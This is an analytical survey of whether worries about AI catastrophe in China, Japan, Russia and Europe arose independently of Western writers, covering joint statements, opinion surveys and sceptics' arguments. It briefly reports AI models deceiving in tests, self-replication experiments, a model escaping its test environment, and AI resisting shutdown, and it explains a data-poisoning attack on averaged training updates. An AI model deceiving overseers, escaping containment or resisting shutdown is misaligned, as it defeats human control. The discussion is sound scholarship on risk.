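The best evidence of independence would be a warning given before any contact with Western colleagues, but Yao could hardly have given one, because his American career came before he took up AI risk. His reasons are more informative than the dates. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he attributes to "several experts" the fear that people could not control machines smarter than themselves. He also says, without attributing the point to anyone, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional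 algorithm design. This would occur readily to someone who made his name in the theory of computation, and it is close to Zhang Bo's complaint that nobody can promise what a neural network will do. Yao may therefore have borrowed the fear about control and reached the point about guarantees from his own expertise.

His warnings became much stronger after the dialogues began. At the July 2024 conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and the Shanghai dialogue took up deception the following month. His Western colleagues may have persuaded him. But AI had also improved a great deal since 2020, and by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had published tests in which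 models behaved deceptively. The timing fits either explanation, and both probably played a part.

Zeng's position has changed less. In March 2024 he again compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants, and in 2026 he was still saying that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe. He had given his main reason before the first dialogue and kept to it, so he does not seem to have got it from the meetings.

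If concern did come first, the original worries may have been more independent than the joint statements suggest. But the statements would then be weaker evidence of what other scientists think, because organisers who invite scientists for their concern about AI will get a statement expressing concern, no matter how many uninvited scientists would have refused to sign it.

Some Chinese experts who seem to be outside this circle have also warned about AI. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing, who heads a national cybersecurity laboratory at Guangzhou University. In 2020 he wrote that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves, which he said would be a disaster for humanity. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports a warning by Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025. At the Shanghai conference that July,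 he said that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improved itself. Neither man is on the lists for the first four dialogues, nor are Gao and Zhang Bo.

These four show that the concern extends beyond the people who attend the meetings, but not that it arose separately. Gao could borrow from Bostrom without meeting anyone, and I. J. Good had described runaway self-improvement sixty years before Zheng warned of it. A machine that harms people to survive is also familiar from science fiction.

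### A panel in Washington

On 29 April 2026, Xue and Zeng, two of the most frequent signatories, spoke by video link on a Capitol Hill panel about existential risk from AI, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal were there in person (Wong 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). Zeng said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented.

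Tsinghua I-AIIG, the institute that Xue heads, reported that the four had agreed on several main points "despite differing academic backgrounds", including that AI could plausibly become uncontrollable. They worked on different subjects, but some of them had already signed the same documents. Tegmark had signed the Oxford statement with Zeng and the Shanghai statement with Xue, and Zeng had signed the letter that Tegmark's institute published. By Barnett's test, the agreement added very little, because anyone who had seen the lists of signatories could have predicted it. Sanders had also called the meeting to discuss existential risk, so he was unlikely to invite someone who thought there was no such risk.

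The panel was more informative about cooperation. Some Americans argue against limits on AI on the grounds that nobody in China cares about safety. Two prominent Chinese academics publicly told a United States senator that they did care and wanted the two countries to work together. Their statements count against that argument even if they first learned to worry from Americans.

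## How widely is the concern shared, and who rejects it?

Twenty-six people at Chinese institutions have signed the joint warnings about AI, out of many thousands of AI researchers in China. Their signatures show that some prominent Chinese scientists are worried, but not how common the worry is, because the lists leave out everyone who refused to sign or never had the chance. Quotes from Chinese experts who dismiss the danger could also fill several pages.

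This kind of selection can greatly distort the picture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, surveyed before the event, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, at 50.5% on average. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers almost the same question in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' average answer was 16.2%, and the median was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend the event. Anyone who knows Chinese opinion only from signed warnings is relying on a similarly self-selected group.

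### A survey from before ChatGPT

Yi Zeng, who has signed many of those warnings, also worked with Sun to survey what other people in China thought. Their 13-question survey ran online between 18 May and 14 July 2021, and their team shared the link on WeChat. Of the 1,032 valid responses, about 29% came from people who studied or developed AI, 27% from other natural scientists, 5% from scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest from people in other occupations. The sample included 63 experts with honours from the Beijing Academy of AI or three national associations for computing, AI and automation.

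| Statement | All respondents | Honoured experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | About 76% | 81% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses existential risks | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |

"Strong AI" here covered both AI that matches people in every respect and superintelligence. If everyone answered every question, at least 45% of respondents thought both that strong AI endangers human existence and that somebody should build it. Most of them therefore probably meant that a catastrophe was possible, not that they expected one. The question included no probability, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both have said yes.

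When Zeng and Sun asked what the risks were, the most common answer was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. The honoured experts mentioned a lack of trustworthy guarantees, which is similar to Zhang Bo's and Andrew Yao's complaint about neural networks. They also mentioned machines becoming self-aware, which resembles Zhao Tingyang's fear, and competing with people for resources, which resembles Bostrom's argument. So the 72% did not all have the same reason.

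Few of the honoured experts thought the danger was near. About three expected autonomous AI to reach human level by 2030, while 13 expected it to reach at most the level of a fruit fly. Among all respondents, the most common predicted date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere, but their comparison does not support this. They note that about 89% of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, and compare this with dates of 2109 and 2118 from a survey by Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist. That 89% is everyone who chose any date. Walsh's survey, reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), also asked about an easier milestone than strong AI, a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

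The survey predates ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so respondents could not have been reacting to one or repeating the other. Its recruitment was weak, however, because the link spread through the contacts of a team that works on AI ethics, and people already interested in strong AI were more likely to answer 13 questions about it. The results may not have been entirely what Zeng hoped for. He argues in China Daily that safety should come first, but he and Sun reported that most respondents wanted strong AI and that preventing it would go against the majority.

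### Students with other worries

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students, about half from that university and half from Tsinghua. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant up to 20 yuan, or less than three dollars. Students are not experts, but the payment probably attracted many with no special interest in AI risk.

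Only 17% of the students agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed. When asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

The students ranked existential risk much higher among the dangers of AI itself. It came third overall, after surveillance and misinformation and ahead of political tension, inequality and bias. They may have thought extinction unlikely but terrible, much as the think tank CAICT later described loss of control. Surveillance was the most common top worry even though it touches directly on the Chinese state and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which might have made them cautious.

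The researchers borrowed several questions from American polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Might AI cause human extinction? | 17% agreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| Should large AI projects pause for six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities) |
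| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% for | 70% for (Rethink Priorities) |

The students seem less worried than the Americans, though this may partly reflect a difference between students and adults in general. A 2022 cross-national Ipsos poll found a similar difference, with 78% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans saying AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. But American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them to rank causes of extinction, so the students' low ranking of AI is not unique to China.

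The two surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people, so the fall from 68% in Zeng and Sun's survey to 17% here does not show that concern collapsed in three years. Zeng and Sun asked about the risk from strong AI, whereas the students could also disagree because they thought such a machine would never exist. This explains only part of the gap, because even if every worried student was among the half who expected AI to surpass people, only about 35% of that half were worried. The rest must come from other differences in wording and in who answered.

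Support for safety rules is much wider than support for slowing down. When Zeng's centre polled people in China about a six-month pause, 27% wanted one for systems more powerful than GPT-4 and another 6% wanted one for all research on large models. But 91% thought large models used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance.

### Who expects human-level AI first?

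Neither Chinese survey drew a random sample of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues came closer with a worldwide survey, inviting everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They have run similar surveys since 2016. In the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, and North Americans in 74. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

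By 2023 the gap had shrunk. Researchers from Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than researchers from all other regions combined, although this comparison differs slightly from the earlier one. Both surveys classified researchers by where they took their first degree. A Peking University graduate working in California counted as Asian, so the figures do not describe opinion inside China.

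An earlier forecast need not mean greater worry. The question was when machines could do all work better and more cheaply than people, and a researcher who expects this soon may look forward to it, as Huang Tiejun did in 2015. Enthusiasm for technology could even lead to both an early forecast and a hopeful outlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. An early date does, however, leave less time to solve the problem of control.

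The forecast dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. That 69-year difference is larger than the gap between Asian and North American forecasts in 2016.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey, which Vincent Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. Members of the Greek AI association gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, the same as the most-cited AI researchers worldwide. This agreement on timing doesn't show whether the Greek respondents feared such AI.

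The researchers in the 2023 survey were divided on the danger itself. More than two-thirds thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median estimate rose from 5% to 10% when Grace and colleagues asked specifically about the inability to control advanced AI. Of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, the researchers thought "take actions to attain power" the least likely. Power-seeking is also the step Thorstad disputes, so agreement that there is some danger did not bring agreement about how it would arise.

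Sceptics may also be missing from these figures, since only 15% of those invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the leading international AI association, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" view for granted. Grace and colleagues had kept their invitations vague to avoid putting people off, and found no sign of a large bias where they checked, but vague invitations could not prevent refusals from people who, like Dietterich, read the questions first.

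When researchers answer questions about AI in their own words, their main worries tend to be more immediate and social than extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found this in thousands of written answers, which the team sorted by hand. The 2023 survey is consistent with this, since 86% of researchers thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The students in Beijing had similar priorities, ranking misinformation above existential risk.

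### Three arguments that strong AI is not coming

About a quarter of Zeng and Sun's respondents thought that strong AI could not be achieved. Scepticism was just as common elsewhere. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* cites a poll by the American researcher Oren Etzioni, in which 25% of leading AI scientists said that superintelligence would never arrive. Some Chinese sceptics have explained their reasons at length, and William Wang's 2015 attack on the singularity was an early example.

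Cai and Xue argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence* that machines do not understand anything. The paper grew out of advice to the government. On 15 March 2016, the day AlphaGo finished its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the Communist Party's General Office and the education ministry asked experts for their views on AI. Cai Shushan, a specialist in cognitive science, replied that there was no reason to panic.

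Cai and Xue divide human intelligence into five levels: nerves, psychology, language, thinking and culture. In their scheme, animals share the first two levels and only people have the other three. They say machines only imitate intelligence at every level and are furthest behind at the top three. In their view, a program may win at Go but cannot appreciate the game, just as a computer that simulates digestion gets no pleasure from a hamburger.

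They base the claim that machines will *never* catch up on the "Chinese room", a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a box of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He assembles correct answers by following the rules, so they believe he understands Chinese. Searle says a computer is in the same position, because it too handles symbols by rule without knowing what they mean.

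Later technology has also undermined some of Cai and Xue's claims about the limits of machines. They said that a machine might fail to recognise a bicycle from a new angle, and that an infant was better than any machine at recognising faces. They thought it extremely difficult for a computer to learn that in Chinese one can "eat a cafeteria" (have a meal there) but not "eat a classroom". Phones now recognise their owners' faces, and ordinary chatbots can tell which of the two Chinese phrases is acceptable.

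No such progress can refute the Chinese room, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. For the same reason, the argument offers no protection against dangerous machines. A machine that planned a cyberattack without understanding the plan would do as much damage as one that understood it. Cai and Xue did worry about catastrophe, but they thought the real threat to human destiny was the creation of artificial life in laboratories, and that the uproar over AlphaGo distracted people from it.

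Liu Bin of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou (not one of the Lius discussed earlier) is more concerned with current methods. *“Weak AI” is Likely to Never Become “Strong AI”* (Liu Bin, 2021) takes both terms from Searle. Weak AI behaves as if it were intelligent, and strong AI really is. He argues that weak AI had advanced enormously in ten years because data, computing power and storage had become plentiful, but strong AI had hardly advanced. Programs still lacked common sense, an understanding of causes and the ability to apply knowledge in a new field. He adds that strong AI has no agreed test, since a machine could pass for human in conversation without understanding anything, and that the lack of a test holds research back.

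Liu Bin also compares AI to aircraft, which did not develop into birds and had no need to. He considers weak AI equally unlikely to turn into strong AI. But aircraft fly faster than any bird and can carry bombs. A system that is "weak" in his sense could likewise outperform people at everything, so his conclusion could be true and AI could still be dangerous.

Liu Bin's list of missing abilities was relevant to the danger, since a machine without them could hardly outwit anyone. Later systems have weakened this part of his case. In the Fudan experiments, models planned how to copy themselves and dealt with obstacles, and in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. These systems still make mistakes that a person would not, but his claim that the gap with human ability had barely narrowed is much harder to defend than it was in 2021.

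Chen Xiaoping, a computer scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China, makes the narrower claim in *Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, 2021) that existing AI can be applied only in "closed" settings. Go is a clear example because the board and rules are fixed and every possible move is known in advance. In other settings, people first have to close the problem by deciding what the machine will encounter. Chen infers that the remarkable abilities of existing AI do not come entirely from its own learning.

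Since then, companies have released language models that respond to requests nobody listed beforehand, and agents that work on the open internet. Chen's claim has not held up as a limit on where AI can be used, but it still has some force as a limit on where AI can be trusted, because these agents remain unreliable on long or unfamiliar tasks. A sealed test environment is an attempt to create a closed setting, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that it can fail to stay closed.

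Chen was writing about the technology of his time and did not claim that strong AI is impossible. He also discussed a different kind of risk. He traced many ethical problems to market-driven innovation and proposed an alternative that would direct technology towards problems such as care for the elderly.

### Danger without a mind

A person can doubt that machines have minds and still worry about AI risk. In *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the Chinese computing society's magazine, Li Guojie (2026) says that AI is not artificial consciousness and objects to phrases such as "machine values". He nevertheless warns against "unconscious intelligence" that keeps changing the real world, outside the constraints of human civilisation and without a "kill switch". He accepts most of what Cai and Xue say about minds but still fears a loss of control. On this point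 he is closer to the standard argument than the 2021 paper by Huang and Gao, which emphasises consciousness.

Other Chinese critics dispute how people talk about the risk. Xu Yingjin, in *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of Interpretation"), blames science-fiction films for giving the public needless hope and panic about AI. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues from Marx's theory of history that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from its use, which ultimately depends on how a society organises production. On this view, the main remedy is a better economic system. That would not help if a machine's makers used it for good purposes but could not stop it.

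Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies, objects on political grounds that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling them. The companies may well benefit, but their motive for talking about a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent, just as Beijing's diplomatic motives do not show that Chinese scientists are insincere.

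### Where the doubts came from

A reader who discounts Chinese warnings because they follow Bostrom must also discount Chinese doubts that follow Anglophone writers. Seven of the 38 works Liu Bin cites are his own. For the case against strong AI, he relies on Searle, Judea Pearl's remark that deep learning amounts to "just curve fitting", the American psychologist Gary Marcus's list of ten weaknesses, and an article in which J. Mark Bishop calls AI "stupid". He also mentions the argument from Gödel's theorem, which Zhao Tingyang used for a different purpose.

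Cai had closer contact with his source, Searle. He published a long discussion with Searle in 2007 and also recalls talking to him when Searle chaired a forum at Tsinghua. As with Yao and Bengio, it is unclear whether the contact or the agreement came first.

Cai and Xue also quote Confucius on the need to combine learning with thought, and Mencius, who held that the heart can think while the eyes and ears cannot. Their argument would be the same without these quotations. It relies more on Searle, without whom they could still say that machines were behind in 2016 but would have little ground for saying "never". People on the other side of the debate also sometimes cite the Chinese tradition without relying on it.

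Their opponents also borrow from Western philosophy. Wang and Ma maintain that none of the obstacles facing AI is insoluble in principle. They defend the possibility of a conscious machine with functionalism, the Western theory that Searle designed the Chinese room argument to attack, so part of the Chinese dispute continues a Western one.

By Barnett's test, Liu Bin's agreement with Cai and Xue adds little. Both rely on the Chinese room argument, and anyone who knew that could have predicted much of what they would say about understanding. Yuan's conclusion is also fairly predictable, since Marxism is compulsory at Chinese universities and many scholars there learn to ask who controls a technology before asking what it can do. Chen's argument about closed settings is harder to predict from these sources. AI researchers elsewhere had long distinguished closed problems from open ones, but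 he used the distinction to examine what real systems could do. Among the sceptics, he is the nearest equivalent to Zhang Bo, who also began with working systems.

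## Where did concern in Japan, Russia, Europe and elsewhere come from?

Alexey Turchin helped bring the standard argument to Russian readers by translating it. The *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American group that works on threats to human survival, describes him as an active member of the Russian Transhumanist Movement and credits him with all the Russian translations on the group's website. Two of the translations have titles that match papers by Yudkowsky, including the one on AI and global risk that also exists in Chinese. Another title matches a well-known paper by Bostrom on existential risks.

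### A translator with ideas of his own

The page gives no dates for the translations, so they may have come before or after Turchin's first book. *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008) surveyed the ways humanity might die out this century, and a Moscow publisher issued an edition in 2010. Yudkowsky had finished a draft of his AI paper by August 2006, and Bostrom's paper dates from 2002, so Turchin had time to read both before he published.

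In his later work *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, he acknowledges this influence. He credits Yudkowsky with the idea of a friendly AI that could stop every other threat, and Bostrom with the ideas of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones and giving one body the final say over global risks. The other writers he names in that passage, David Brin and Richard Posner, are both American.

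Turchin's own contribution is mostly to organize such ideas. He divides responses to catastrophe into a Plan A, to prevent it, and a Plan B, to help people survive it. Each plan goes through the same stages, from analysis and planning to funding and action. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and David Denkenberger, who worked in the United States, sort AI disasters by how powerful the AI is. They argue that the main danger at each level is a different kind of disaster, and they say that sorting disasters this way helped them find risks that earlier lists had missed.

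A classification can reveal gaps in a list, but it does not test whether the items are likely. Anyone who knew which authors Turchin had translated could have predicted that he would fear superintelligence, so by Barnett's test his agreement with them adds little evidence.

Some of his ideas would have been harder to predict. In an article for the Lifeboat Foundation, he imagines a message from space containing a video in which extraterrestrials explain their language and promise great benefits to anyone who runs the attached code. But even this idea has a British forerunner. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 television serial that the astronomer Fred Hoyle co-wrote, a radio signal carries instructions for building a dangerous computer.

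Turchin (2019) says in *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019* that Russia combines advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk, and that its rate of air and car accidents is ten times that of developed countries. He adds that most work on preventing global catastrophe happens in the West, and that even the best Western policies may fail if the disaster starts elsewhere. This is a reason to worry about where a catastrophe might begin, but it doesn't address whether AI could cause one.

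Russia also had its own research on catastrophe. The mathematician Nikita Moiseev worked at a Moscow computing centre where, in the 1980s, scientists modelled how a nuclear war would affect the climate. Russian scholars have since cited him alongside Turchin. The writers Turchin names on AI are Yudkowsky and Bostrom, though the Moscow research would be one place to look for a Russian source of his concern.

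### What Japanese researchers heard in Tokyo

On 11 and 12 March 2023, the British AI safety company Conjecture and the Japanese company Araya held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference. Their conference website, *Event details*, states that AI safety research in Japan and the West had progressed "mostly independently". If that were true of research on loss of control, Japanese concern would be unusually valuable as evidence.

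However, according to the organisers' later account, Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, ideas about alignment had received very little attention in Japan, although people there discussed AI safety. Japanese researchers had therefore worked independently on other safety problems and had not arrived at the standard argument on their own.

The event was designed to change this. Conjecture and Araya's announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, lists explaining the control problem to Japanese researchers as the first goal, though the organisers also hoped that Western guests would learn about Japanese thinking. The Long-Term Future Fund, a Western charity fund, funded the event. The *JAC2023 Agenda* begins with a talk by Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, and a conversation between Jaan Tallinn and Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya, on AI safety in the West and Japan.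 Two half-hour sessions follow, the first on alignment and the second on Japanese safety research.

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He has often said that Yudkowsky's writings persuaded him of the danger from AI. He went on to co-found the Future of Life Institute and a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge.

Of the 65 participants, 27 came from Japan, 21 came from the West and 17 joined online. In a survey afterwards, nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned about alignment, and most respondents reported urgency or concern about it. Western participants tended to find the event less useful, which suggests that ideas passed mainly from Western participants to Japanese ones. Some participants then began translating alignment texts into Japanese, and Araya hired at least one person to work on alignment full-time.

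These attendees expressed concern just after two days of talks intended to produce it, so its source is easy to trace. They could have rejected what they heard, so their reaction is some evidence of their own judgment. But Araya had picked the Japanese guests, and people who found the subject silly had little reason to spend a weekend on it.

The disagreements are more informative. Conjecture reports that one senior researcher from RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, thought people clearly could not control a superintelligence but might be able to live alongside it. The researcher accepted the claim about control that Western speakers had come to defend but did not infer that the outcome would be a disaster, a combination nobody could have predicted from the standard argument.

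Conjecture attributes such views to Buddhist and Shinto assumptions, which it thinks lead Japanese researchers to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and aligned by default. This resembles Song's explanation for calm among Chinese philosophers, and it has the same weakness. Conjecture's explanation comes from visitors who had trouble getting their message across and had no survey to support it. They also report a simpler obstacle, which is that the word "alignment" translates badly into Japanese, so the idea of a misaligned machine was harder to grasp.

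Some Japanese scientists had been thinking about advanced AI for years. Hiroshi Yamakawa heads the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, one of the groups at the conference. Since 2015 it has promoted human-like AI modelled on the structure of the brain, which it hopes will live in harmony with people. Yamakawa's position is close to Huang Tiejun's in 2015, since both men chose the brain as their model and hoped for a good result. In 2019 Yamakawa proposed that a network of intelligent machines might help keep the peace between human societies. He worried about human extinction, but he thought the danger was people armed with new technology and that AI might be part of the solution.

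Official discussion had also begun before the conference. Takahashi (2024) dates the first academic meetings on AI and society in Japan to 2015. He advised the communications ministry on its draft guidelines for AI developers, published in 2017, which include a principle that people should be able to control AI systems. The guidelines show that Japanese officials recognized the importance of control without a British company telling them. They are not evidence that anyone in the ministry expected a superintelligence, and newspapers around the world were already carrying Western warnings about one by 2015.

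### Generals, billionaires and poisoned data

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a computer scientist from Morocco, began with a problem about unreliable computers. He worked on it at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and explains it in the Future of Life Institute's *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019).

Three generals surround a city, and they must all attack or all retreat. General A favours attack and General B favours retreat. The city has bribed General C, who tells A that he will attack and tells B that he will retreat. A counts two votes for attack and attacks alone. Comparing notes with B beforehand would not have saved him, because if B said that C had promised to retreat, A could not know whether C had lied or B was misreporting him. When the generals cannot sign their messages, no method guarantees agreement if a third or more of them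 are traitors.

Computers that work together face the same difficulty, because some may break down or be taken over by attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning* defines the AI version of this problem as training an accurate model even when some participants supply corrupt data or behave arbitrarily.

In a common training method, many computers or users each propose a small change to the model, and the system adopts the average. El Mhamdi points out that a single participant can move the average as far as they like by proposing an extreme enough change, just as a billionaire who walks into a room of poorly paid academics raises the average wealth there into the millions. Similarly, a few very active accounts on a video site could lead the system to recommend anti-vaccine films to parents who search for medical advice.

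The median, or middle value, is harder to move than the average. One billionaire hardly affects it. But a proposal to change a model contains a separate value for each of its adjustable numbers, of which there may be millions, and this gives an attacker somewhere to hide. Suppose that honest proposals differ from one another by a small amount ε on each of *d* numbers. The total distance between two of them is then about

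ε × √*d*

An attacker can copy the honest proposals on every number except one, and shift that one by as much as honest proposals usually differ in total. When the system compares total distances, the attacker's proposal looks no more unusual than an honest one. If each proposal contains a million numbers, the attacker can shift the chosen number by 1,000 times the normal disagreement on it. El Mhamdi and his colleagues found that repeated small shifts of this kind could lead even a simple model to a very bad result.

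Their defence combines two kinds of median, one for the proposal as a whole and one for each number separately. It works only if at least three-quarters of the participants are reliable. It also slows training, because the system must ignore some honest proposals along with the suspicious ones. El Mhamdi estimates that one version would run at a fraction (*N* − *F*) ÷ *N* of the normal speed, where *F* of the *N* participants are malicious. If a third were malicious, training would slow by a third, but with 20 hostile accounts among two billion the slowdown would be negligible.

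None of this comes from Bostrom. The Byzantine generals problem does come from the United States, where Leslie Lamport and two colleagues published it in 1982, but they were writing about the reliability of computer networks, not superintelligence.

El Mhamdi had also met the people who made the standard argument famous. He gave the interview at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico, where he discussed superintelligence with Carl Shulman of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He also worked on "safe interruptibility", a term that a researcher at DeepMind and one at Bostrom's institute introduced in 2016 for the problem of building machines that do not learn to avoid being switched off. His work on hostile participants therefore looks largely independent of the standard argument, but his work on interruption does not.

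At the conference, El Mhamdi disagreed with most of the people he spoke to about superintelligence. They thought a superintelligence would spot poisoned data because it would be better than people at everything. El Mhamdi, who had changed his mind three times in three months, replied that it would still face deadlines. To learn fast enough, it would have to rely on observations from others, and some of these might be lies. He imagined intelligent clouds of gas on a distant planet that agree to act stupid when the machine arrives to study them. When his host objected that a superintelligence would expect such tricks, El Mhamdi answered that it would have limited time to check.

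His point adds a route to disaster that the standard argument largely neglects, in which a few hostile people corrupt a capable machine. Like Zhang Bo's complaint about fragile neural networks, it also somewhat supports the claim that engineers cannot guarantee what their systems will do. It does not support the claim that a machine would seek power.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, extended the work to language models. They argue that nobody can build a model that is both arbitrarily accurate and arbitrarily secure. High accuracy seems to require memorising enormous amounts of data, some of it private and much of it written by strangers, some of whom are malicious. A mathematical limit is the same in every country, and any reader can check the proof. But "safety" in the title mostly means protection against leaks and manipulation,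 and the paper does not prove that superintelligence is uncontrollable.

One of the co-authors is Lê Nguyên Hoang, a French mathematician who makes popular science videos and helped start Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge which online videos deserve to be recommended. He and El Mhamdi also wrote a book in French on making AI reliably beneficial, so their agreement should not be counted as two independent opinions. EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data* names both among the students and researchers who worked with Rachid Guerraoui, another co-author of the 2022 paper.

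EPFL's *Vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2019) presents El Mhamdi's subject as an alternative to the popular fear of learning machines. It dismisses the uglier visions of them as probably fiction, then turns to dangers that already exist, such as poisoned data and fake news. El Mhamdi himself treated the feared dangers and the existing ones as parts of one problem. He regards social media that people cannot stop watching as an early case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

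### Programmes in Paris, Nairobi and the Spanish-speaking world

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and others started the French safety centre CeSIA in 2024, after teaching courses on AI safety with the French association EffiSciences. In September 2025 it launched an international appeal for "red lines" on AI. One of its two partners in the appeal was Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which had helped organise the first dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists. CeSIA's contribution has been to bring the argument about AI risk to French students and officials, and to press governments for agreements.

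Similar organisations exist further south. In Nairobi, the lawyer Cecil Abungu founded the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers to work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Abungu and two colleagues argued in 2023 that countries that don't build advanced AI can still influence the rules for it. In the Spanish-speaking world, the Spanish researcher Jaime Sevilla helped set up the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks). It has studied AI regulation and how Argentina could feed itself if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption darkened the sky.

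Abungu and Sevilla have both been affiliates of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, so their belief in the threat probably has much in common with that of its British staff. They add local knowledge about how to respond. Abungu's argument would interest a Kenyan diplomat even if the case for the danger came entirely from Cambridge. But listing Kenya, Argentina and Estonia as three more countries "worried about AI" would be misleading, because all three examples come from the same network.

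Governments used the term "AI safety" without necessarily sharing the concern about catastrophe. In 2024, Japan set up what Takahashi calls the world's third AI safety institute. Its first guide to testing covered topics such as harmful output, false information, fairness and privacy. The French and Indian institutes, both announced in January 2025, also began without an explicit focus on catastrophe.

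This has changed a little. In 2025 Japan and France joined other countries in testing AI agents, though the tests were for leaks, fraud and weak protection against cyberattacks. India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks. By then the term was standard in international AI safety reports, so its use in the guidelines is weak evidence that Indian officials had studied the question themselves.

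### Lem, Anders and Jonas

Three European writers thought about the power of machines long before any of these organisations existed, and none of them could have read Bostrom. In 1964, a year before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a long speculative work about the future of technology.

Lem discusses an "intelligence amplifier" that would do for thinking what an excavator does for digging. He then considers what would happen if people let such machines govern a whole society, which he calls "electrocracy". People could see a machine's decisions but not understand how it reached them, because a system complicated enough for the job would be too complicated to explain. Even if they kept the right to overrule it, they would have no way of knowing when they should. Lem feared that people would become dependent on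 machines, and he had little patience with stories in which robots revolt.

Lem's later fiction came closer to the standard argument. In *Golem XIV*, which he completed in 1981, an American military computer grows far more intelligent than its makers and loses interest in war. It lectures visiting scientists on the defects of the human species, explains that a mind like its own can reach higher levels by rebuilding itself, and finally falls silent. The generals have lost control of the computer, but it does not want their power. Lem imagined that a superior mind might have goals unlike ours, but he did not conclude that it would destroy us.

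*Summa Technologiae* appeared too early to borrow from Good or Bostrom, but Lem and Good had sources in common. Lem took the idea of the amplifier from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, and had learned to read English by working through Norbert Wiener with a dictionary. Ashby, whom Lem read in Kraków, belonged to a small London dining club for scientists interested in cybernetics, whose members also included Good and Turing. Lem drew his own conclusions from these sources, so he is better evidence of independent concern than a translator would be, but he was less independent than the date alone suggests.

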